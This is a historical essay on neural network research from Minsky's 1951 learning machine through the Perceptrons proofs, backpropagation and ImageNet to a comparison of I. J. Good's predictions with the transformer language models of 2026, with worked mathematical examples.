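Minsky had begun with neural networks. He recalled in *How I became interested in neural networks* that as a student he read McCulloch and Pitts, whose theory showed that networks could imitate any machine, and that he wanted a more specialised theory of networks that could learn.

In the summer of 1951, Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built a learning machine at Harvard with about forty artificial neurons. It had 300 vacuum tubes and stored its memory in the positions of forty control knobs, which it turned with motors and clutches. The machine simulated a rat in a maze. The rat moved at random at first, and each correct choice made the machine more likely to repeat that choice. An accident in the design allowed several rats to run at once, and the others tended to follow one that had found a good path. The Scientist's *Machine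 Learning, 1951* quotes Minsky as saying that he and Edmonds were so fascinated that they "sort of quit science for a while" to watch. Because much of the wiring was random, the machine kept working when individual neurons failed.

However, it could not plan. In his doctoral thesis, completed at Princeton in 1954, Minsky tried to solve this by giving a network a second memory, so that it could predict the result of an action before taking it. In *My PhD thesis on learning machines*, Minsky (2011) described the thesis as several hundred pages on how neurons could form and test hypotheses. He never published it, and he thought nobody had followed up its ideas.

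Minsky told the *New Yorker* in 1981 why he had stopped. He had naively hoped that a large enough network with enough memory loops might "get lucky" and learn to envision things. He eventually concluded that the idea was either bad or needed a network of thousands or millions of neurons, which he did not have the money to build.

If early neural networks failed because the idea was bad, larger ones would have failed too, but if they only had too few neurons, the obstacle would disappear once neurons became cheap. Minsky's former student Daniel Hillis blamed the number of neurons. In Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, recorded in 2016, he recalled building a highly parallel computer in the 1980s partly to run larger networks. He increased the possible number of neurons perhaps ten thousandfold and was still short by a factor of between a thousand and a million. When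 people built large enough machines, he said, networks worked with much the same algorithms that researchers had imagined in the 1950s and 1960s.

Hillis wrote with hindsight, and he understated how much training methods had changed. He was right that size mattered a great deal. But Minsky's published case against networks in 1961 was mainly about how they were organised, and most of it would apply to a network of any size.

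### The arguments against networks in 1961

Minsky agreed with Ashby that the number of possible trials grows too quickly for faster hardware to help much. He estimated that a game of chess has about 10^120 possible paths, too many to search even for a parallel computer made of every particle in the galaxy.

Planning helps much more. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible paths. If the problem-solver first finds four intermediate goals, spaced evenly along the way, five searches of four steps each are enough:

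5 × 10^4 = 50,000

Ashby had made the same point about finding the components of an answer separately. Minsky concluded that a machine must analyse a problem and choose its subgoals, which simple networks could not do. His argument counts against expecting intelligence from parallel hardware alone, but it counts less against Good, who wanted parallel operation mainly to recall associations quickly and did not propose to search every possibility.

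A network that learns by small adjustments searches by hill-climbing. It changes its settings slightly, keeps the changes that improve its performance, and repeats. Minsky valued this method because the work of finding an improvement grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But on difficult problems he expected most small changes to have no effect and a few to have a large one. A plot of performance against the settings would then look like flat mesas separated by cliffs, and a hill-climber would wander on the flat parts without learning which way to go.

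Even when a machine succeeds, it may not be clear which of its decisions deserve the credit. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem. In a simple scheme that he described, a reward changes the probability p of making the same choice again to

new p = q · p + (1 − q)

where q is a number between 0 and 1. If q is 0.9, a choice with a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a win, even if it was a blunder that the other moves made up for. Turing's P-type machine had the same fault, since one reward made all its recent tentative choices permanent. If a game involves a million decisions, giving each a millionth of the credit works only when they contribute almost independently. Minsky thought that many researchers on random networks did not feel the urgency of this problem.

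Minsky's example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg at IBM that was meant to learn to write other programs, each 64 instructions long. When one of them worked, Friedberg's program became more likely to use the same instructions in the same places. It solved a few extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than chance would have. Minsky explained that an instruction is useful only as part of a group, so rewarding each one separately is a mistake.

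Samuel's checkers program assigned credit better than Friedberg's. At each move it scored the position directly, scored it again by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to correct its weights, so it learned at every move instead of once per game. This is good evidence that a machine needs frequent and specific feedback, but not evidence against neural networks, because a network could replace Samuel's weighted sum and learn from the same differences. Friedberg's program was not a neural network either, so its failure shows a weakness of crude reinforcement in general.

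Minsky's criticism of the perceptron was more specific. Its association units respond to randomly chosen points, and he thought chance would almost never produce a unit useful for an abstract class such as "figures having two separated parts". The machine could then only add up the evidence from its units. To account for every combination of n properties, it would need about 2^n additional cells, or more than a million for 20 properties. He and Seymour Papert later supported their doubts about simple perceptrons with mathematical proofs in a 1969 book.

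Minsky wanted a machine to describe what it saw instead of merely classifying it. It might describe a box that contains a circle above a triangle as

IN(box, ABOVE(circle, triangle))

The program can reuse the same formula for other scenes by replacing the shapes, and any shape can have its own description. The formula can therefore express the kind of relationship that Rosenblatt's perceptron could not handle, such as which object is left of the square. A person can also read the description and see where it is wrong. Newell and Simon later presented this as an advantage, noting that researchers can inspect a program and often find its flaw after a few runs. In a trained network, the corresponding knowledge is spread over many connection strengths. But the advantage depends on somebody knowing how to write such descriptions or a program that produces them, and nobody knew how to do either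 for recognising a face.

Minsky concluded that network researchers were studying how far a machine could get with little built in, whereas he and his colleagues used everything they knew to build the most powerful systems they could. He expected that the supposedly brain-like systems would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed ones in problem-solving, though they might supply useful components. His arguments were strong against the networks of 1961, but they do not justify "never", because they do not rule out that a larger network with several trainable layers could form its own useful properties and subgoals.

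### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon stated the general principle behind their work when they received the Turing Award in 1975. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into structures called expressions, and that can create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression stands for an object if the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process, which the machine can then carry out.

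Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By general intelligence they meant intelligence of the same scope as in human action. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They presented this as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells.

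The claim of sufficiency is fairly easy to accept. Newell and Simon noted that the system they defined closely resembles a general-purpose computer. If a computer can simulate a brain in enough detail, a large enough computer can be intelligent. An artificial neural network running on a computer is also consistent with the hypothesis, so sufficiency gives no reason to prefer explicit rules to trained connections.

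The claim of necessity is more controversial, and the main reply to the symbolic school challenged it. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that much of everyday understanding is skill that people acquire through experience, and that it may not rest on any set of facts and rules. If so, a programmer has no theory to write down, but a network might still learn the skill from examples. Such skills do not by themselves refute Newell and Simon, since the brain could use symbols that people are unaware of. But their definition requires expressions that stay the same until a process changes them, and symbols that can stand for any expression. It is far from obvious that a network with distributed memory contains either.

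Papert rejected the assumption behind both positions. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he argued that even if all thinking has a common mechanism, that mechanism may explain very little about a particular kind of thinking, just as the origin of life does not explain how tigers got their stripes. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to understand the mind from a single principle. But a forecast of what machines will be able to do does not require that understanding, because engineers may build an intelligent machine without understanding how it thinks.

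### Superhuman machines without neural networks

Several leading members of the symbolic school expected machines to surpass people, at least in some respects, so this expectation did not depend on neural networks. Minsky wrote in 1961 that the world was on the threshold of an era "quite possibly dominated" by intelligent problem-solving machines. In 1964 *Fortune* reported his prediction that computers would in many ways be smarter than people within thirty years. He thought a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, but might never come if they loafed.

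Newell and Simon argued that a person is no less determinate than a computer, since genes and experience program people too. They expected that a program would eventually do practically everything a human brain can. Simon also looked forward to computers that would surpass people by solving countless problems too poorly structured for them. But most of his forecasts that gave a date were about particular achievements or matching human work, not a machine that far surpassed people at everything.

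The symbolic school had a version of the step on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed using the General Problem Solver to find better sets of differences for its own table. Minsky called the idea of using a problem-solver to improve its own methods "old and familiar", but thought this was perhaps the first specific proposal for doing so. Unlike Good, he did not argue that the improvements would lead to further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

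Samuel disagreed with the optimists, although his checkers program was one of their best examples. He told *Fortune* that programs would one day instruct a machine to design and build a more powerful one, but only after people had understood how to do this and shown the machine, so people would remain in control. He acknowledged one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, but thought this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

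*Fortune* supported Samuel's doubt with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. The estimate is mistaken, because ten billion cells with 100 connections each, the magazine's average, would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the published figure.

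## Minsky and Papert's proofs, the decline of neural networks and their return

Minsky's arguments against perceptrons in 1961 were mostly informal. The mathematician Seymour Papert joined him at MIT in 1963, and the two set out to turn these arguments into theorems. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) presented part of this work, which classified geometrical properties by the kind of computation needed to detect them. The full theory appeared two years later in a book that many people have blamed for ending the first period of neural network research.

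In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied machines without loops, like Rosenblatt's simple perceptron. Each fixed unit receives input from some points of the retina, and training can change only the weights of the units' connections to the output and the output's threshold. This design alone does not limit what the machine can compute, because a single unit could compute the whole answer and pass it to the output. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted either the number of points connected to each unit or the distance between those points.

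### Four inequalities

The best-known limitation concerns an even simpler device, a single artificial neuron connected directly to two inputs. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂, and let the neuron fire if the weighted sum reaches a threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it must satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
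| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training method can find any.

Researchers knew this long before the book. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, according to Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. They also knew the remedy, which is to add a unit between the inputs and the output. If this unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2, the output neuron receives

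x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and otherwise 0. Minsky and Papert counted a machine that computes it using a fixed extra unit as a perceptron, so it is misleading to say they proved that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or. Their theorems are about how large the units must become as the retina grows.

### Order and parity

The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its units depends on, and the order of a property is the lowest order of any perceptron that can detect it. Some properties, such as convexity, have a surprisingly low order. A figure is not convex if it contains two points with a point between them that lies outside it. A perceptron can use a separate unit to check each set of three points for this, so convexity has an order of at most 3, however large the retina is.

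Parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of points are on, is much harder. For two points, it is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on a retina of n points has order n, so at least one unit must be connected to every point. On the Mark I's 400-point retina, that unit would need 400 connections, while Olazaran gives the machine's limit as 40.

The proof replaces each unit with a weighted sum of "masks", units that fire when all the points in a given set are on. This does not raise the order. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so shuffling the points does not change the right answer. One can therefore average the weights over all shuffles, which gives every mask of the same size the same weight. Liu explains this averaging step, the group invariance theorem, in an online account of the book.

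If m points are on, the number of active masks of size j is m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial in m of degree j. The weighted sum in a perceptron of order k is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m rises from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree at most k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

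### Very large weights

Even where a suitable perceptron exists, its weights may be impractical. With three points, masks can compute parity as

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

The weights double in size with each additional point in the mask. With 20 points, the largest is 2^19 = 524,288. If all 20 points are on, more than a million masks are active, and their weights, whose absolute values total about 1.7 billion, must sum to exactly 0. A small error in the weights would give the wrong answer.

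Minsky and Papert found that for some properties the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. They concluded that no simple analogue device could store the necessary range of weights for retinas of more than about 20 points. This was a serious objection to machines like the Mark I, which stored its weights as motor positions.

Minsky and Papert also found Rosenblatt's convergence theorem less reassuring than it seemed. It guarantees a solution after a finite number of corrections, but a machine with finitely many settings could also find one by trying them all. They showed that for some geometrical tasks, the time to converge grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

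### Connectedness

A figure is connected if all its parts join up. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of connectedness also grows without limit as the retina grows. For a retina of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges meet, some units would have to take input from many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert gave a simpler proof for perceptrons whose units each take input from only a small region. It uses a figure of three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The whole figure is connected if the two pieces join the middle bar to different bars; otherwise, one bar is separate.

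The bars are so long that no unit can see both ends. Changing one end therefore changes the weighted sum by an amount that does not depend on the other end. Suppose that the threshold is 0 and that the sum for the initial figure is −1:

| Left end | Right end | Connected? | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No | −1 |
| Bottom | Top | Yes | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Top | Bottom | Yes | −1 + 2 = 1 |
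| Bottom | Bottom | No | −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 |

Each single change must raise the sum above 0, so both together raise it further, and the machine wrongly accepts the last figure. Other numbers would give the same result. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as inputs.

An ordinary computer can easily test whether a figure is connected. It marks one point of the figure, then all the neighbouring points that are on, then their neighbours, until it finds no more. If any point that is on remains unmarked, the figure is not connected. Minsky and Papert were surprised by how little memory a serial computer needed for the task.

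David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost indistinguishable by eye. This argument defends the perceptron well as a model of immediate perception, but less well as a design for an intelligent machine, because people can also count the dots or follow the lines with a finger, and a simple perceptron can do nothing equivalent.

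### What the proofs left open

The theorems do not apply to networks with loops or to networks that can train several layers, so they did not cover the machine Good proposed in 1965, in which activity circulated and connections could change throughout.

The number of units needed to compute parity depends heavily on the kind of unit. Suppose that each unit is an artificial neuron connected to every point on the retina. One fires if at least one point is on, another if at least two are on, and so on up to n. If the weights of their connections to the output alternate between 1 and −1, the sum is 1 for an odd number of points and 0 for an even number. With three points on, for example, it is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. A retina of 400 points needs only 400 such units, instead of the astronomical number of masks. This is consistent with the parity theorem, because every unit is connected to the whole retina.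 A property of very high order can therefore still be easy for a network to compute if its neurons have many connections.

Minsky and Papert knew about such machines, which they called Gamba perceptrons, but proved little about them. They thought it important to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with many layers, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem. They were firmer in a 1971 report for their funders, where they wrote that almost nothing was known about what Gamba perceptrons could compute, but that they believed it was little more than low-order perceptrons could. Gamba perceptrons can, however, compute parity, which low-order perceptrons cannot.

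Bernard Widrow, who had led a neural network group at Stanford, thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it incapable of anything. He called their results "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had studied. He was right about the scope of the proofs, but his group had not found a satisfactory way to train those networks.

### Why research declined

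Minsky told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argued that the proofs could be interpreted in more than one way. In his account, people came to read them as a reason to abandon all neural networks because the symbolic approach was becoming established, and this reading helped to justify that approach's position.

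The dates support the view that the decline began before the book was published. Of the three main American groups that Olazaran studied, only Rosenblatt's was still working on neural networks by then. Widrow's group and the one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had both left the field in the mid-1960s after failing to solve the same problem.

That problem was how to train more than one layer. In a single-layer network, the trainer knows what the output should be and can correct the connections that lead to it, but nobody knows in advance what a unit in the middle of a larger network should do. Widrow's group had a good method for one layer and some partial methods for two, but no general method. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, his method for a single neuron worked very well in adaptive antennas, and later in modems and telephone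 echo cancellers, so he turned to those applications.

At SRI, Charles Rosen and his colleagues were running out of money and ideas. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic research. They then built Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic descriptions of its surroundings to plan its actions. Rosen said it took up to two years to persuade the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

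Rosenblatt had funding problems too. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, said its grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000, whereas ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. One of Rosenblatt's colleagues at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which from the 1970 budget onwards required military research to have direct military relevance. The amendment may have cost Rosenblatt some of his remaining grants, but it came too late to explain why he never got the larger ones.

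More money might not have helped much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the 1960s. Digital computers were improving quickly, and researchers at the main centres of symbolic AI had the best access to them. Network researchers had built machines with adjustable analogue weights, but these were becoming obsolete, and simulating a parallel network on a serial computer was slow.

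Rosenblatt died in a boating accident on 11 July 1971, his forty-third birthday. He was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to combine sight and hearing and to describe what it perceived. Neural networks were already in decline by 1965, but his death removed their most prominent defender just as the book's reputation was growing.

The early dates do not rule out some influence by Minsky and Papert, because their arguments were older than the book. Minsky had been criticising perceptrons publicly since the late 1950s and had advised SRI as a consultant. Rosen complained that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". The book probably also prolonged the decline. In 1970 or 1971 Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, told Minsky that he had a method for training networks with several layers. By Werbos's account, Minsky called the work unpromising. Minsky later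 told Olazaran that he remembered the idea but had not considered it practical.

Olazaran convincingly explains why a theorem about one-layer networks came to count against networks with several layers. But he goes too far in concluding that the case against neural networks was no more compelling than the case for them. The researchers who most wanted to train several layers admitted that they had failed. It was therefore reasonable to move to another subject, even though the problem turned out to have a solution.

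### The defence of 1988

Minsky and Papert answered their critics in an expanded edition of the book, denying that it had caused the decline. They said research had slowed because nobody had found a better way to assign credit within a network, and because perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that harder problems required.

Papert also objected that the book was about what particular machines could and could not do. He said that more than half of it dealt with things perceptrons could do, and that researchers, in a culture that favoured universal judgements, had taken it as "a proof that neural nets were universally bad". In his essay *One AI or Many?*, which appears on Daily Papert, he retold the usual history as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial.

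The defence is accurate about the theorems but less convincing about Minsky and Papert's intentions. In 1969 they dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and described a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception that they feared would haunt artificial intelligence. Readers who took the book as an attack on the whole approach had some reason to.

### How backpropagation trains a hidden layer

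The solution to the training problem was backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. It requires a change to the artificial neuron. A neuron that can only give 0 or 1 usually does not respond at all to a small change in a weight, so the trainer cannot tell which way to adjust it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams therefore used neurons whose output rises smoothly:

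output = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias, which acts as a threshold. The output is 0.5 when s is 0, approaches 1 as s becomes large and positive, and approaches 0 as s becomes large and negative.

Let y be the output of the network and t the correct output. The error signal at the output neuron is

δ_y = (t − y) · y(1 − y)

where y(1 − y) is the slope of the curve. A hidden neuron, one between the inputs and the output, gets its error signal from the output neuron, backwards through the connection between them. If the hidden neuron's output is h and the connection has weight v, then

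δ_h = h(1 − h) · v · δ_y

If there are several output neurons, the hidden neuron adds up the error signals passed back from each. Every weight then changes by η · δ · x, where x is the activity at the sending end, δ is the error signal at the receiving end and η is the learning rate. A bias changes in the same way, with x = 1.

The following numbers, which are invented, show one such correction. Two inputs connect to a hidden neuron and also directly to the output. Both inputs are 1, so for exclusive-or the correct output is 0. With the weights in the "before" column, s is 0 for both neurons, and both give 0.5. The error signal is −0.125 at the output and 0.25 × (−2) × (−0.125) = 0.0625 at the hidden neuron. With η = 1, the weights change as follows:

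| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input to output | 1 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| Hidden neuron to output | −2 | −0.0625 | −2.0625 |
| Bias of output | −1 | −0.125 | −1.125 |
| Each input to hidden neuron | 1 | +0.0625 | 1.0625 |
| Bias of hidden neuron | −2 | +0.0625 | −1.9375 |

The output falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The hidden neuron inhibits the output neuron, which was too active, so the correction makes the hidden neuron more active without anyone having to specify what it should do.

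Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network of this shape on exclusive-or. After 558 passes through the four examples, the weights from each input were −6.4 to the hidden neuron and −4.2 to the output. The weight from the hidden neuron to the output was −9.4. The biases were 2.2 for the hidden neuron and 6.3 for the output. These weights give the following results:

| Inputs | Hidden neuron | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
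|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.90 | 6.3 − 8.5 = −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.01 | 6.3 − 4.2 − 0.1 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0.00 | 6.3 − 8.4 = −2.1 | 0.11 |

Training produced a hidden neuron that detects when no inputs are active, whereas a person designing the network would probably have made it detect two active inputs. In a very small way, the network had formed its own useful property. Minsky had thought in 1961 that random networks would hardly ever do this.

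### Several inventors

Many people had worked on the idea behind backpropagation. Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962 but had no theory of how well it would perform. Engineers used similar calculations to control systems that change over time. The French researcher Yann LeCun traced these calculations to late-1950s work by the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin, and others have pointed to a 1969 book by Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho. In 1970 the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method of calculating derivatives backwards through a computation.

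Werbos developed his version in his 1974 thesis. His examiners were not satisfied with an application to neural networks, so he used the method to forecast nationalism and social communication. He proposed the neural application again at a conference in 1981. LeCun and the American David Parker each published similar methods for neural networks in 1985.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their version of backpropagation in 1986, and their work made the method popular. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached them by word of mouth, but Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until after publication. LeCun, who had his own claim to the method, acknowledged the historical importance of the 1986 work. It showed that hidden neurons could learn useful things on a range of tasks. The three researchers presented it as an answer to Minsky and Papert, whose pessimism they called misplaced.

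Rumelhart and his colleagues had also written that their networks nearly always found a solution in practice. Minsky and Papert were not persuaded. They pointed out in 1988 that backpropagation is a form of hill-climbing, which tends to fail as problems become larger. It can also stop at a point where every small change makes the result worse, although a better solution exists elsewhere. Papert added that the new demonstrations used toy problems and could easily have been run on the computers of 1970. Nobody could settle the question with the networks of the time, because neither side had a theory of how training would behave on a much larger scale.

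### ImageNet, 2012

For a time, the sceptics seemed to be right. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, recalls that neural network research "died again" after its second period and reappeared two decades later as deep learning, which trains networks with many layers.

One difficulty was that the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. The slope of the smooth curve is never more than 1/4, so in a network with eight layers and weights of about 1, the signal may be tens of thousands of times weaker when it reaches the first layer. Large networks also need many examples; with too few, they memorise the ones they have and do badly on new ones.

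LeCun had meanwhile improved the design for images. Rosenblatt's simple perceptron classified images by how much they overlapped, so training it on a square on the left of the retina did not help it recognise one on the right. LeCun's convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position, so they can detect a feature wherever it appears. Each neuron takes input from only a small region of the layer below, but the region of the image it depends on widens with each layer. With windows three points wide, a neuron in the second layer depends on five points across the image, one in the third on seven, and one in the fiftieth on 101. The proof about the three bars does not apply to such a network, because neurons in its later layers can receive information from both ends.

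The turning point came in 2012, at a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs trained on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and then had to name the objects in new images. They could make five guesses per image, and an answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won with convolutional networks that had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The next best team's entry, which relied on features that people had designed, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent.

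The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet. Five networks without this extra training would still have won easily, with an error rate of 16.4 per cent. Each network had eight layers of trainable connections, about 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. Most neurons used a simpler curve, which gives 0 if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever the neuron is active, so the error signal shrinks less. When the researchers removed any middle layer, the results worsened, which is good evidence that depth mattered.

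So many weights would have been useless without ImageNet, for which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had paid many people online to label photographs. The Toronto team added shifted and mirrored copies of each image to the training data. They also switched off half the neurons in some layers at random during training, so that no neuron could rely too much on particular others.

The computing power came from graphics processors, chips developed for video games that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Two of them took five or six days to train one network. Training required about 90 passes through the images, with roughly four billion operations per image in each pass, or 4 × 10^17 operations in total. A mid-1960s computer doing a million operations a second would have needed more than 13,000 years.

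Minsky had wondered whether his early networks failed because the idea was bad or because they were too small. They were far too small, but making them larger would not have been enough, because Widrow and Rosenblatt had no reliable way to train a second layer of any size. Backpropagation provided one in 1986, but another quarter of a century passed before there were enough data and computing power to show what it could do with photographs. Minsky and Papert's theorems remain true of the machines they describe, but the two men were wrong to expect little gain from adding trainable layers.

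## The predicted designs compared with the machines of 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, as Good expected, but of a kind he did not describe. Most are language models, which predict how a text continues. Most also use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017 for machine translation.

### How a language model works

A program first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through layers of artificial neurons, and the last layer produces a new token, as Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains. The process repeats until the answer is complete. The largest models probably have about a hundred layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

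Each layer begins with a step called attention, which compares the current token with all the earlier ones at the same time. The network computes a list q for the current token. For every token it can consult, it computes a list k to compare with q and a list v to pass on. Token i then gets the weight

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …), where sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

and d is the length of the lists q and k. The layer adds up the v lists in proportion to these weights. Suppose the text so far is "Ferries stopped because they", and the scores for "they" are 3 with "ferries" and 0 with each of the other two words. Leaving out "they" itself, "ferries" gets a weight of 0.91 and the others get 0.045 each, so most of what the layer adds to "they" comes from "ferries". Good had compared human recall to calling out for a doctor in a crowded house. Attention is a similar kind of search, but it covers only the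 text in front of the model. What the model learned in training is in its connection strengths.

The rest of the layer is a block of neurons much like those of the 1986 networks, and engineers still call it a multi-layer perceptron. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the current list, puts the sum through a curve, and adds its contribution to the list. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as attention. A program then picks a token, usually with some randomness.

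### Prediction first, then reward

The connection strengths start out random. Developers show the network a huge amount of text and have it predict each token from the ones before it. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, its error is −ln p, which is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and grows as p falls. Suppose the text is "The ferry charges a fare", and the network has to predict the last word:

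| Next token | Probability given | Correct value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| fare | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| fee | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All others together | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The connections that lead to "fare" change to raise its score, and those that lead to the other tokens change to lower theirs. Backpropagation carries the differences back through all the layers, and gradient descent changes each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

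A network trained this way continues texts, so it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement. David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies the insides of neural networks, explained in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training strengthens the network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over.

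In a common version, the network tries the same problem several times. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and three of ten attempts are right, the average reward is 0.3. Each right attempt counts as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and each wrong one as −0.3. Training changes the connections to make every token of a right attempt more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, in proportion to these values.

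This method has a fault that Minsky criticised in 1961. It gives a blunder in a successful attempt as much credit as the step that saved the attempt. It still works because a blunder appears less often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so its probability falls over many attempts. The network has also learned a lot from text before the rewards begin, so it succeeds often enough to learn from them. Friedberg's program did not have this advantage, because it was meant to learn to write other programs from nothing.

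Good's main expectations and suggestions compare with these machines as follows:

| Good's expectation or suggestion | Leading models of 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A vast network | Trillions of connections, but only millions of neurons | Borne out |
| A vast number of parts working at once | Chips that do many calculations at once | Largely borne out |
| Command of ordinary language | Fluent in many languages | Borne out |
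| Meaning learned, not programmed | Learned from text | Borne out |
| A computer at the network's call | Models run programs and proof checkers | Borne out |
| Distributed memory | Many neurons for each fact, but most neurons have one main job | Partly borne out |
| Instruction like a child's | Text first, then examples and rewards | Borne out only for reinforcement |
| Neurons linked by radio | Neurons simulated on ordinary chips | Not borne out |
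| Synapses that change in random steps | Gradient descent | Not borne out |
| A design based on the cortex | Layers and attention | Mostly not borne out |
| The intelligence of an animal first | Hard mathematics before reliable sight | Not borne out |

### Size, and what counts as a component

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, most of which are connection strengths. Good instead counted whole artificial neurons, which he priced at ten dollars each, and each neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses.

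OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. It has about 1.5 billion parameters, or roughly 5,000 for each neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a modern AI as having millions of neurons and trillions of connections.

| Network | Neurons | Connections |
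|---|---|---|
| Cortex, on Good's figures | 5 billion | 5 trillion or more |
| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | About 1.5 billion |
| Leading models of 2026 | Millions | Trillions |

The cortex Good described has hundreds or thousands of times as many neurons as the leading models, but about the same number of connections. Neither comparison is quite fair, because a transformer reuses the same neurons for every token. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it computes each neuron's activity 100,000 times.

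This also makes it hard to check Good's guess that a billion components might be enough for a well-designed machine, and ten trillion for one designed without much care. The models of 2026 work with far fewer than a billion components if each neuron counts as one, but they need trillions if each parameter does, despite a lot of careful design.

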